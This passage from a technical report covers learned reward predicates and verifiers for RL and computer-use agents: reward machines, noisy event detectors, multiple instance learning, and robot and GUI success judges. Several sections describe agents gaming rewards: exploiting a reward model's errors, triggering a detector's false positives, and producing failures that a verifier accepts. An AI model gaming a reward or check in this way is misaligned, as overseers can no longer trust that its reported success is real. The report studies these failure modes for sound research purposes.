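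A hand-written definition can be wrong in the same way, and an agent can exploit it just as easily. Its advantage is that somebody can read it and check how it handles pouring. The capture-the-flag results suggest that people often fail to notice such problems, so this advantage is smaller than it looks.

### Better definitions written by hand

One alternative to labelling is to put more effort into the handwritten definition. This is better when the environment records the relevant fact, as WorkArena's database does. If a sensor reliably detects swallowing, "has drunk" takes one line of code, and labels would only introduce errors.

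Software can help with more complicated rules. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool in which a user writes a formula, uses examples to inspect what it means, and revises it if that differs from what they intended. The paper's authors have a background in logic and still found the tool useful for refining their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations, though they report this from experience and not from a controlled test.

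Hand-written checks can also work well as rewards. Wang and colleagues trained copies of a phone agent with different sources of reward. The copy trained with the benchmark's own hand-written checker reached a success rate of 54.6 percent on the easier tasks, compared with 45.4 percent for the copy trained with the best language-model judge. The final measurements appear to use the same checker, which would favour the copy trained with it.

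### Formulas drafted from plain English

A language model can also write the definition. *ReasonSTL* (2026) and *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) both describe systems that translate English requirements into signal temporal logic. If the designer can state the rule clearly in one sentence, this takes far less work than labelling hundreds of rollouts. But translation can't resolve an ambiguity that the designer hasn't noticed. "Has drunk since last exercising" has two readings for an agent that has never exercised, and the formula can express only one of them. *Feedback Makes Perfect* covers only operators that refer to the future, so its system would have to express "since" indirectly.

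A model can check whether an agent has completed a task by writing a program or by judging the screenshots directly. *VeriCUA* (2026) compares the two. The programs were more accurate in all three environments it reports: 82.4 against 78.4 percent on phone tasks, 75.9 against 73.4 on desktop tasks, and 76.9 against 71.6 on scientific software. They were still wrong about a fifth of the time. The paper's own system inspects the application before writing the program, and may decline to give a verdict. On the phone tasks it gave a verdict for 82 percent of rollouts, and 95.1 percent of those verdicts were right. None of these comparisons includes a predicate trained on labelled rollouts, so they don't show whether a learned predicate is more accurate than a written program.

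Someone also has to check the drafted formula, and people tend to approve the formulas they read. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example behaviour alongside the specification. Greenman and colleagues' results support this indirectly, since their participants made far fewer errors judging a given trace than writing a formula. In the earlier exercise example, a single rollout in which the agent exercises on step 2 and never drinks would reveal the missing "always". A program can find such rollouts by computing traces on which two candidate formulas disagree. The person then labels a handful of rollouts to test a definition, rather than the hundreds needed to train one.

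### Hand-written rules over learned events

The designer can also learn L and write g by hand. For "has ever drunk", this means training a detector for "the agent swallows water now" on labelled steps and writing a two-state automaton. This is better than labelling whole rollouts when the event is hard to define but the rule about it is simple. The designer can reuse the same detector for "has drunk exactly once" and "has drunk at least three times", but would have to relabel whole rollouts for each predicate if learning from those labels instead.

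Single steps may also be easier to label consistently. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators judged whether individual actions of computer-using agents served the user's task. Across 2,264 actions, their agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people. This is well above Rosset and colleagues' figures for whole rollouts, although the questions were different and an annotator had already removed uninformative steps. But an episode of 100 steps may need 100 labels instead of one, and a single false detection makes "has ever drunk" true for the rest of the episode.

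Whole-rollout labels have the clearest advantage when nobody can list the relevant events in advance. The experts in *AgentRewardBench* also recorded whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects. There are too many possible side effects to write a rule for each. A general-purpose judge, GPT-4o mini, could not replace the experts on this question, because they found side effects in only about 7 percent of the rollouts it flagged. But the 89.3 percent agreement between experts was for success alone, so it does not show that people would label side effects consistently enough to train on.

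## Learning to detect the event of drinking

Formulas and reward machines both work on propositions, which were given in the earlier examples. A line of code that compares coordinates may be enough to detect "the agent is at the door now". "The agent swallows water now" is harder to detect, because a robot's camera records pixels, which have to be turned into a yes or no at every step. The usual solution is to train a classifier on labelled examples.

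### Training a detector

The training data are rollouts in which every step has a label for every proposition. For the kitchen, people might watch recordings and mark the steps on which the agent swallows. A neural network takes each step as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training raises that number on the marked steps and lowers it on the rest. The trained network is a learned labelling function, L̂, which combines with a handwritten g to give the learned predicate g(L̂(h)).

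The detector's input must differ between steps where the agent drinks and steps where it doesn't. In the four-state kitchen, the state after each step is not enough, so the detector also needs the action or a picture of the cup at the agent's mouth. A single picture may not be enough, because an agent that swallows can look the same for a moment as one that only wets its lips.

Drinking is also harder to detect reliably when it is rare. If the agent drinks on one step in a hundred, a useless detector that never reports a drink is still 99 percent accurate. A much better detector might catch 99 percent of drinks and correctly reject 99 percent of other steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 99 of the 100 drinks but also raise 99 false alarms on the other 9,900 steps, so half of its reports would be wrong. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives a similar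 example, in which 2 of the 108 cells on a grid contain a coffee machine. If a sensor with the same error rates reports a coffee machine, the probability that the agent has reached one is only 0.65.

### Ground-Compose-Reinforce

Li, Klassen and colleagues, in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), trained agents on rewards that came entirely from a learned labelling function. Their method has four steps:

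1. Train L̂ on a fixed set of labelled rollouts.
2. Write a reward machine for the task, using the same propositions.
3. Let the agent act. After each step, L̂ determines which propositions hold, and the machine moves to its next state and outputs a reward.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary learning algorithm. The policy reads both the environment's state and the machine's.

The last two steps repeat for millions of actions, but only the first uses labels. The environment never supplies a reward of its own.

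This basic version fails when the agent almost never satisfies a proposition by accident. A robot gripper that moves at random will hardly ever lift a box, so the machine stays in its starting state and the agent has nothing to learn from. The method therefore also learns a value function for each proposition and another for its negation. The value function for "the red box is lifted" estimates the average of γᵏ, where k is the number of steps the best policy needs to lift the box. If γ is 0.9, the value is 0.81 when the gripper is two steps from lifting the box and about 0.12 when it is twenty steps away. The method learns these functions from the same labelled rollouts using offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded steps without taking new actions.

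A few rules combine the separate values into an estimate for the whole task:

- For "φ and ψ", take the smaller of the two values.
- For "φ or ψ", take the larger.
- For a transition of the machine, multiply the value of its formula by r + γv(u′), where r is the transition's reward and v(u′) is a rough value for the next machine state, computed from the machine alone.
- For the agent's present situation, take the largest value among the transitions out of the current machine state.

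Five propositions give 2³², or about 4.3 billion, formulas that differ in meaning, and ten value functions are enough to provide an estimate for each.

The estimates can be badly wrong. Filling a cup and emptying it are both easy, so the rule for "and" gives "the cup is full and the cup is empty" a high value, although this is impossible to achieve. The rule for "or" can give a value that is too low, because satisfying either of two conditions can be easier than satisfying one chosen in advance. But the method uses these estimates only as potentials for reward shaping, so even poor ones should leave the best policy unchanged.

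In their experiments, Li, Klassen and colleagues gave up this guarantee by using Φ(x′) − Φ(x), without the usual γ in front of the first term, because the agents learned much better that way. The kitchen example shows the risk. The earlier potential is 1 once the agent has drunk and 0 before that and after the episode ends. With this potential and the reward at the door, an agent that drinks and leaves now gets 1 for drinking and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for leaving, so its return is 0.9. An agent that drinks and stays forever also has a return of 0.9, since it no longer loses 0.1 on every later step, so the agent has no reason to leave.

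### The experiments in GeoGrid and DrawerWorld

GeoGrid is an eight-by-eight grid with six objects, each with a colour and a shape. Its five propositions cover whether the agent is at a red, green, blue, triangular or circular object. The training data were 5,000 rollouts of 100 random actions each. DrawerWorld has 11 propositions and a simulated robot gripper that can open two drawers and lift three boxes. The researchers steered the gripper by hand to record 350 rollouts, and never deliberately handled more than one box in a rollout.

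The main baseline was a reward model, a network that reads the history and predicts the reward for each task directly. It learned from the same rollouts, labeled with the correct rewards, and an agent then trained on its predictions. The table gives the average return over five training runs, computed from the true labels. "Composed" is the full method.

| Task | Best recorded rollout | Composed | Composed, no shaping | Reward model |
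|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence: red, green, then blue triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Loop: repeat that sequence | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 |
| Logic: visit all six objects in colour order | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Safety: red, blue, then green, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Hold-Red-Box: lift it for as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Pickup-Each-Box: red, blue, then green | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
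| Show-Green-Box: find it and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The first four tasks are in GeoGrid and the last three in DrawerWorld. Two methods that imitated the recorded actions never scored above 0.05. Shaping based on the machine state alone did almost as well as the full method in GeoGrid but scored 0 on every DrawerWorld task, so the value functions for single propositions were essential there.

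On Pickup-Each-Box, the agent learned to lift three boxes in order although no recorded rollout contained this behaviour. The detectors could detect it because they classify one state at a time, and the data included states with each box in the air. Li, Klassen and colleagues say that the rollouts need to cover the possible states well but not the possible sequences of states.

The reward model failed differently in each environment. In GeoGrid it predicted rewards near zero for almost everything, probably because successes were rare in the data. In DrawerWorld the agent exploited the model's errors by finding behaviour for which the model predicted large rewards, while the agent's true return stayed near zero.

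This comparison favours the composed method in one respect, because it was given the rule. On Pickup-Each-Box, the reward model had to infer the task from data that contained no successes, whereas the other agent received a machine that specified the order red, blue, green. The result therefore shows the value of knowing g as much as the value of learning L. But a lack of successes can't fully explain the reward model's failures, because it also scored 0 on Show-Green-Box, where about 22 percent of the recorded rollouts succeeded.

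The labels came from a handwritten function that read the simulator, so the detectors learned to reproduce that function. In DrawerWorld, the input was 78 numbers giving the positions of the gripper and the objects, which makes "the red box is lifted" far easier to detect than it would be from video. The experiments show that the method needs few rollouts, but they don't show that people could have supplied the labels, or that detectors trained on human labels would be good enough.

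Every step also had a label for each proposition. The GeoGrid data contain 500,000 steps with five propositions each, or 2.5 million labels. At one second per label, a person would need almost 700 hours. The paper suggests crowdsourcing or self-supervised learning as alternatives to handwritten labels, but tests neither.

Writing the machine took much less work. Li, Klassen and colleagues also asked language models to draft machines for the GeoGrid tasks from English descriptions. OpenAI's o3 produced a correct machine in all five attempts at each of the four tasks. The older GPT-4o did the same for three tasks, but its machines for Logic were always off by a single transition.

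### How false detections accumulate

"Has ever drunk" is sensitive to false alarms because one is enough to make it true for the rest of the episode. If a detector wrongly reports a drink on a fraction p of steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an episode of 100 steps without a drink, this gives:

| False alarms per step | Chance of a false "has drunk" |
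|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

Suppose that half of all episodes contain a drink and the detector never misses one. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step, the predicate is true in every episode with a drink and in at least 63 percent of those without. So even though the detector is rarely wrong on a single step, the agent has actually drunk in only about 61 percent of the episodes where the predicate is true.

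Missed drinks do not build up in this way. A detector that catches 90 percent of drinks misses an agent's only drink 10 percent of the time, but if the agent drinks three times, the detector misses all three only 0.1 percent of the time. For "has ever drunk", a designer should therefore set the detector to report a drink only at very high confidence, even if it then misses some drinks.

False alarms affect other predicates differently. For "has drunk since last exercising", the next exercise clears a false alarm, so the risk of error depends on the number of steps since the agent last exercised. For "has drunk exactly once", a false alarm makes the predicate true of an agent that has not drunk and false of one that has drunk once.

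If a real drink lasts several steps, one apparent remedy is for the machine to require two detections in a row. With independent errors at 1 percent, a given pair of consecutive steps produces two false alarms one time in 10,000, and the chance of a false "has drunk" over 100 steps falls from 63 percent to about 1 percent. Whether this works in practice depends on whether the errors are independent.

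### Why the errors are not independent

A trained network gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. If it mistakes holding a cup under the tap for drinking, it will make the same mistake on the next step, when the cup has barely moved. Errors on neighbouring steps usually share a cause, such as a reflection, an unfamiliar cup or an arm that blocks the camera.

A detector might be perfect in 99 kitchens out of 100 but report a drink on every step in the last one because of its wallpaper. Its average false-alarm rate would still be 1 percent per step. The chance of a false "has drunk" in a randomly chosen kitchen would also be 1 percent, rather than the 63 percent that independent errors would produce over 100 steps, so shared causes can reduce the average error. But requiring two detections in a row would no longer help, because the false detections in that kitchen are consecutive.

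Whether the agent can choose the conditions that cause the error also matters. It can choose to hold a cup under the tap, for example, but not to change the wallpaper. If holding a cup under the tap always triggers a false positive, an agent that trains on the detector's output can learn to do it in every episode, like the earlier agent that always poured its water away.

### Three ways to track an uncertain event

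*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) compares three ways for an agent to keep track of a reward machine's state when its detectors are unreliable. In the simplest example, a robot must dig up gold and carry it to a depot. The robot can't distinguish gold from pyrite, a worthless mineral, but it has an estimate of the probability that each cell of the grid contains gold. It assigns 0.8 to each of four distant cells, which do contain gold, and 0.6 and 0.3 to two nearer cells, which contain pyrite.

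The naive method treats each detection as certain. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the machine moves to "has gold"; otherwise it stays in its current state.

Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state. For a predicate such as "has drunk" or "has gold", with b for the current belief and p for the detector's estimate at this step, the update is

new b = b + (1 − b)p

This is correct if every step gives independent evidence. But digging ten times at the cell with an estimate of 0.3 raises the belief to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, even though repeated digging doesn't change whether the cell has gold.

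Temporal dependency modelling trains a model to predict the machine state directly from the whole history. In the gold example, a simple rule does the same job by counting each cell only the first time the robot digs there. The three methods give these beliefs that the robot has gold after ten digs at one cell:

| Method | Cell with estimate 0.3 | Cell with estimate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 1 |
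| Independent updating | 0.97 | 0.9999 |
| Temporal dependency modelling | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The robot trained with the naive method often dug at the nearby cell, which had an estimate of 0.6, and took worthless pyrite to the depot. With independent updating, it dug repeatedly at the same cell. With temporal dependency modelling, it dug at several different cells, which is sensible because two of the distant cells together give a probability of 0.96 if their estimates are independent.

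Updating one step at a time can also leave an earlier guess uncorrected when later evidence contradicts it, as Li, Chen and colleagues prove with a small counterexample. The same problem arises in the kitchen. Suppose the agent has filled its cup and something then blocks its view for one step, during which it may or may not have drunk. A belief of 0.5 is reasonable. On the next step the agent sees that the cup is still full, so it has not drunk and the belief should fall to 0. The update rule can only raise the belief, because "has drunk" never goes from true to false in the machine. A model that reads the whole history can make the correction.

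They prove that all three methods can be exact when the agent sees the full state of the environment and has an ideal detector. If part of the state is hidden, only temporal dependency modelling can always be exact.

### How the three methods performed

The other experiments used neural networks in three simulated environments. In each, the researchers recorded 2,000 episodes of random behaviour and labelled every step with the true propositions and the true machine state. They trained all the detectors on these data. The policies were then trained on the true rewards but had to choose their actions using only the detectors.

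In Traffic Light, an agent must collect a package and drive home, and it is penalized on arrival if it has run a red light. Its only camera faces forward, so it can't see the light when it reverses into the junction. The naive agent often reversed through a red light to save time. Its tracker could record only "ran a red light" or "did not", with no option for "unknown".

In another environment, also called Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the hall and must leave the house only when the dishes, stove and rubbish have all been dealt with. Each chore has a 1 in 3 chance of being done already, but the robot can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen. With independent updating, the robot often stayed in the hall while its belief that the chores were done rose. If the detector outputs a probability of 1 in 3 for each chore on every step, ten steps of waiting raise the belief that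 all three are done to about 95 percent, although the true probability is 1 in 27, or about 4 percent.

Over eight training runs in each environment, temporal dependency modelling performed almost as well as an agent that received the true labels. The naive method and independent updating worked well in some environments, but each failed completely in either Traffic Light or Kitchen. A recurrent network that didn't use the reward machine made little progress in any environment.

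The detectors in Traffic Light and Kitchen kept training on labelled data from the learning agent. These experiments show that hidden information causes trouble even with plenty of relevant labels, but they don't test detectors on unfamiliar behaviour.

Li, Chen and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a ready-made detector in Traffic Light, giving it pictures of the scene and a description of each proposition. On recorded rollouts, it did nearly as well as a detector trained on the true labels. A designer might therefore avoid labelling steps for events that a general model already recognizes, although the model's errors can also share causes.

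Temporal dependency modelling loses the main advantage of *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, which is that the same detectors work for any machine. A model trained to predict the machine's states for "has drunk" must be retrained for "has drunk exactly once". It also needs examples of every transition, some of which may be very rare. For a two-state predicate, the model is close to a classifier for the whole rollout, except that its training labels give the machine state at every step.

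The two papers also use detectors for different purposes. In the 2024 experiments, the true reward determined what the agent learned, and the detector only informed its choices. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that replacing the detector leaves the best behaviour unchanged, although it can make learning harder. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, the detector produces the reward, so an error in it changes what the best behaviour is. The belief-tracking methods would not fix this, because they help an agent estimate whether it has drunk but assume that somebody else knows the answer during training.

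Two other approaches relax different assumptions. Prob-IRM learns the machine from uncertain labels. Neural reward machines use a known machine, with an external reward in place of labels for each step. Both are discussed under learned automata.

### Systems that propose their own propositions

All these methods start from a list of propositions that somebody has chosen. Robot planning researchers also try to learn the list, which they call predicate invention. They use "predicate" to mean a property or relation of objects at one moment, such as "the cup is on the table". This corresponds to a proposition in this report, not a history predicate.

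*From Pixels to Predicates* describes a system that starts with a few short demonstrations recorded as images. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, proposes many candidate propositions and evaluates from the images whether each one holds. An optimization procedure then keeps a small set that supports a good planning model, which describes when the robot can use each skill and what that skill changes. In a new scene, the vision-language model evaluates the propositions in this set, and a planner searches for a sequence of skills that reaches the goal.

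*ExoPredicator* extends the idea to changes that happen without the robot, such as water heating in a kettle. It learns propositions together with the processes that change them, including how long those processes take, by combining a language model's proposals with Bayesian inference.

Both systems keep propositions that help a robot plan, which may not be the ones a person cares about. In the kitchen, drinking and pouring have the same effect on everything the agent can do next. A planning model needs "the cup is empty" to predict whether the agent can drink, but adding "the agent swallowed water" doesn't help unless a goal involves swallowing. Predicate invention can reduce the work of listing propositions, but it doesn't identify which ones matter to a person, so a designer who wants "has drunk" still has to specify that swallowing matters and check that the proposed detector responds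 to swallowing, not just to a cup near the mouth.

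## Learning one classifier for the whole rollout

The detectors in the previous section needed a list of propositions and a label for every step. A designer who has neither can ask people to watch each kitchen rollout once and record a single answer, "drank" or "did not drink". A program then has to learn the predicate from those answers. The GeoGrid detectors needed 2.5 million step labels for 5,000 rollouts. Labeling the same rollouts with one answer each would take 5,000 labels per predicate, or about 83 hours of work at a minute per rollout.

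The program is a sequence classifier, a function f that reads a whole history h and returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the predicate is true. It is usually a neural network. If rollout i has history hᵢ and label yᵢ (1 for "drank" and 0 for "did not drink"), training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average over all rollouts of

−yᵢ log f(hᵢ) − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − f(hᵢ))

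This quantity, the cross-entropy loss, is small when the output is close to the label. For an output of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 if the agent drank and 2.30 if it did not, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. The designer chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, to turn the output into true or false.

### Finding the step that mattered

A "drank" label on a 100-step rollout means that the agent drank at one or more unknown steps. A "did not drink" label is more informative, because it means that none of the 100 steps was a drink. Training therefore favours whatever occurs in the "drank" rollouts and never in the others. This may include filling the cup, unless the agent fills the cup without drinking in some of the rollouts.

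Multiple instance learning is the branch of machine learning for this problem. The training data are bags of items, called instances, and only the bags have labels. Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. If rollouts are bags and steps are instances, this is the definition of "has ever drunk".

A simple classifier of this kind gives each step t a score pₜ and combines the scores. It can take the largest score, but training on a "drank" rollout then raises only the score of the highest-scoring step, so training can reinforce an early wrong guess about which step was the drink. It can instead use the "noisy or", 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which spreads the credit over all the steps. But 100 steps that each score 0.02 then have a combined score of 0.87, although no single step looks like a drink.

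Neither formula depends on the order of the steps. Order doesn't matter for "has ever drunk", but it does for "has drunk since last exercising", so the classifier for that predicate needs a memory.

### A hidden state learned from whole-rollout labels

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add such a memory. Their labels are numbers instead of yes-or-no answers: each label is the rollout's total reward G, without discounting. They assume that the rewards depend on a hidden state m, which changes from step to step:

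mₜ₊₁ = δ(mₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

G = sum over all steps of R(sₜ, aₜ, mₜ₊₁)

The learner receives only the states, the actions and G. It has to find a starting value m₀, an update rule δ and a reward function R that minimize the squared error in G. In the kitchen example, m could be the same bit as before, which δ sets to 1 when the agent drinks, and R could give a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the bit set.

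The hidden state could be a fact about the environment that the rater sees but the state leaves out, or a fact about the rater, such as a mood that earlier events changed. The labels alone don't distinguish the two. If raters tend to forget a drink at the start of a long recording, forgetting becomes part of the learned predicate.

Early and colleagues compared four networks. Three use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps.

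- The Markovian baseline predicts each step's reward from the state and action alone, and adds up the predictions.
- The embedding LSTM reads the whole rollout and predicts G from the final hidden state.
- The instance LSTM predicts a reward at every step from the current hidden state, and adds up the predictions.
- The skip-connection LSTM does the same, but its reward predictor also receives the current step directly, so the hidden state only has to store what matters from the past.

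### Timer, Moving, Key and Charger

Four of the test tasks take place in a square area, in episodes of 100 steps. The state is the agent's position and nothing else. Each task has a treasure zone, and the reward for being there depends on the history:

- **Timer:** −1 per step in the first half of the episode, +1 per step afterwards.
- **Moving:** +1 per step, but the zone slides left and right.
- **Key:** +1 per step if the agent has already visited another zone to collect a key, and otherwise 0.
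- **Charger:** a reward per step equal to the agent's charge, which rises by 0.02 for each step in a charging zone, up to 1.

The Key task has the same form as rewarding the agent at the door only if it has drunk. Collecting the key corresponds to drinking, and the treasure corresponds to the door, except that the agent earns more the longer it stays at the treasure.

For each task, the researchers generated 5,000 rollouts of random actions, and a program computed the labels from the true reward function. They also controlled the mix of rollouts. In Key, a quarter never collected the key, a quarter collected it but did not then reach the treasure, and half did both. A designer with only whole-rollout labels could not have told the first two groups apart, because both earn 0.

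The table gives the mean squared error on held-out rollouts, averaged over ten training runs. The first number in each cell is the error in the total reward, and the second is the error in the reward for a single step, which the networks were never trained on.

| Network | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian baseline | 130.8 / 0.217 | 22.24 / 0.068 | 7.764 / 0.011 | 7.783 / 0.025 |
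| Embedding LSTM | 3.151 / 101.8 | 13.04 / 3.033 | 0.360 / 0.010 | 0.689 / 0.037 |
| Instance LSTM | 7.313 / 0.263 | 11.13 / 0.069 | 0.488 / 0.002 | 0.628 / 0.005 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.605 / 0.073 | 5.307 / 0.026 | 0.391 / 0.001 | 0.125 / 0.001 |

In Key, the skip-connection network cut the typical error in the total (the square root of the figure above) from about 2.8 to 0.6. The embedding LSTM predicted the total slightly better, but its single-step error was about as large as the baseline's. A network can therefore predict the total for a whole rollout accurately and still be wrong about which steps mattered.

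Early and colleagues also swapped labels between rollouts to imitate careless raters. On every measure except the step rewards in Timer, at least 30 percent of the labels had to be swapped before the skip-connection network did as badly as the baseline trained on perfect labels. The swaps were random, so the test does not cover systematic mistakes.

The labels were also more informative than a yes or no. A total of 40 in Key means the agent spent 40 steps in the treasure zone with the key, whereas "drank" records only that a drink occurred at some point. The experiments show that a network can recover a hidden bit from whole-rollout labels, but not how many yes-or-no labels from people this would take.

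In one handwritten test rollout in Key, the agent went to the treasure without the key and stayed there. The network's hidden state gradually drifted from values typical of an agent without the key to values typical of one with it. The likely cause is that the training rollouts included many long stays in the treasure zone with the key and very few without it. In the kitchen example, the equivalent error would be classifying an agent as having drunk because it has stood at the door for a long time. A two-state automaton can't drift in this way, because only the *drink* proposition leads out of its first state.

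### Why the policy needs the hidden state

Early and colleagues trained agents by placing the network between the agent and the environment. After each step, the network updates its hidden state and gives the agent a reward. The agent then chooses its next action based on both the environment's state and the hidden state. The hidden state resets at the start of each episode.

A kitchen agent needs the hidden state for the same reason it needed the bit. In the experiments, agents trained on the true reward performed poorly when they could not see the true hidden state. Agents with the skip-connection network's reward and hidden state came closest to the performance of agents with the true versions of both.

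In Timer and in a fifth task, a modified lunar lander, they even did better. The lander had to spend 50 steps on a pad, take off again and hover. The true reward was the same throughout the hover zone, but the learned reward was mistakenly higher in the upper half, which happened to make the task easier to learn because the lander is less likely to sink out of the zone from there.

Sharing the hidden state with the agent limits the choice of classifier. Early and colleagues avoided transformers because a transformer processes all the steps together and has no single state that it carries forward in time and could pass to the agent. This limit doesn't apply to a policy with its own memory, such as a language model with its transcript in context.

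### From one verdict to a reward for each step

The simplest way to use a classifier as a reward is to give f(h) on the last step and 0 on all the others. The agent then gets no feedback until the episode ends.

Alternatively, the designer can apply the classifier after every step and reward the change in its output:

rₜ = f(hₜ) − f(hₜ₋₁)

where hₜ is the history up to step t. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate outputs cancel, so the total is the final output minus the initial one. For the two kitchen agents, the outputs might be:

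| Step | First agent | Output | Reward | Second agent | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0.1 | – | – | 0.1 | – |
| 1 | fills | 0.2 | 0.1 | fills | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | drinks | 0.9 | 0.7 | pours | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | leaves | 0.9 | 0 | leaves | 0.1 | 0 |

The first agent collects 0.8 in total, most of it when it drinks, and the second collects 0.

The outputs cancel exactly only without discounting. With γ at 0.9 and a perfect classifier, differencing gives the one-time reward for drinking, so the agent has no reason to leave afterwards. A designer who wants to give the verdict as a reward at the door can keep that reward and add γf(hₜ) − f(hₜ₋₁) at every step, with f counted as 0 once the episode ends. The added term is reward shaping with the classifier's output as the potential, so it leaves the best policy unchanged.

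Differencing also applies the classifier to unfinished rollouts, which it may not have seen in training. Early and colleagues used this method to get step rewards from the embedding LSTM. In Timer, the result was far worse than the Markovian baseline (101.8 against 0.217), although the network predicted totals well. They think this was probably because training never computed the step rewards and so never corrected them. The other two LSTMs avoid this problem by predicting a reward at each step during training. Another remedy is to train on shortened rollouts, but these need their own labels, because the first half of a "drank" rollout may end before the drink.

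### Success classifiers for robots

Before this work, robotics researchers trained classifiers to supply rewards, but those classifiers evaluated individual states. Fu and colleagues (2018) introduced variational inverse control with events, which learns from examples of states in which the desired outcome has occurred. Singh and colleagues (2019) added a step in which a person labels selected states that the robot has reached. Neither kind of classifier could tell the two kitchen agents apart by their final states.

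Recent success detectors are mostly vision-language models that receive a video and a written instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains two such models to score a robot's progress from 1 to 5. The models receive the whole history as video, but the labels describe a property of the final state. Under the scoring rules, a score of 5 means that the final state satisfies every requirement.

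Most of the available recordings showed successes. To create examples of failure, the team paired the same videos with different instructions, or cut the videos short and used another model to check the new labels. Without these examples, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points. The larger model's average error was 0.665, the lowest of the 22 models compared.

Lee and colleagues then used the larger model as the reward for training a real robot arm. The table lists success rates over 20 trials, so each trial accounts for 5 percentage points.

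| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward's larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In earlier simulations, agents learned faster from a model trained to predict progress than from one trained to predict success or failure. Yes-or-no labels may therefore be a poor reward to learn from, even if they are easy to collect.

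A detector can be accurate on one robot and much less reliable on others. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model on about 52,600 episode records to judge success from 10 frames of a recording, plus final frames from any other cameras. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2 percent on 268 new episodes from one model of robot. On 459 episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it ranked a random success above a random failure 89 percent of the time. The figure was 90 percent for the model before this training, so the training brought no gain there.

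Ten frames may also be too few to catch a brief event. If they are evenly spaced over a minute, a swallow that lasts one second will appear in a frame about one time in six. *WorldGym* (2025) reports that GPT-4o judged robot success much less accurately from the first and last frames than from the entire video.

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes a system that judges only one frame of the rollout, the one most similar to generated pictures of success. The frame can come from anywhere in the rollout because the robot's arm may hide the result in the last frame. This resembles taking the largest step score in multiple instance learning. The system could work for "has ever drunk" if one picture is enough to identify a drink, but it could not count drinks or tell whether the last drink came before or after exercise.

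These detectors can also mistake failures for successes. *VLAW* (2026) reports that its reward model accepted too many failures when it gave a plain yes or no, so the system counts a rollout as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8.

### Verifiers for computer-use agents

Developers now get rewards for computer-use agents from models that judge a record of the agent's screenshots and actions. Papers differ on how much of this record the judge needs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) states that the final state usually contains the critical evidence. Rosset and colleagues argue that the judge must draw on every screenshot, because a decisive change can appear briefly in the middle of a long task.

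*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 1,409 rollouts, about half of them successful. In the results below, all three methods used the same vision-language model. The error rates are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

| Method | What it judges | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | each screen in turn, until one looks like success | 34% | 31% |
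| ZeroGUI | the last two screens | 12% | 29% |
| OS-Themis | key steps from the whole rollout | 6% | 18% |

With DigiRL's method, any screen can cause a false positive, which may explain why it accepted so many failures. OS-Themis selects the steps that matter, checks each one, and then reviews the evidence before giving a verdict. The comparison favours using the whole rollout, but the correct answers came from each benchmark's own rules, which in OSWorld, for example, check only the final state. The earlier screens helped the judge work out how the task ended. The test provides little evidence about predicates such as "has drunk", which the final state may not determine.

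A short calculation shows how such errors affect training. Suppose the agent truly succeeds with probability p, and the verifier accepts a fraction a of failures and rejects a fraction b of successes. The expected reward is then

(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in programs that check language models' answers, explains that the constant a drops out when the training method compares several attempts at the same task. The useful signal is multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is about 0.35, 0.59 and 0.76 for the three methods above. For the verifier built by Rosset and colleagues, this factor is about 0.61 on the separate set of 106 rollouts, where the verifier accepted 8 percent of the failures and rejected 31 percent of the successes.

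On this account, errors slow learning down but don't change which policy is best, as long as a and b add up to less than 1. This holds only if the verifier is equally likely to accept every kind of failure. If it always accepts one kind, an agent can learn to produce that kind.

Better verifiers have produced better agents. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a small phone agent that started with a 45.3 percent success rate on the AndroidWorld benchmark. It reached 46.1 percent with rewards based on the last two screens and 51.3 percent with rewards from OS-Themis. A larger agent started at 47.6 percent and reached 51.7 and 54.7 percent, respectively.

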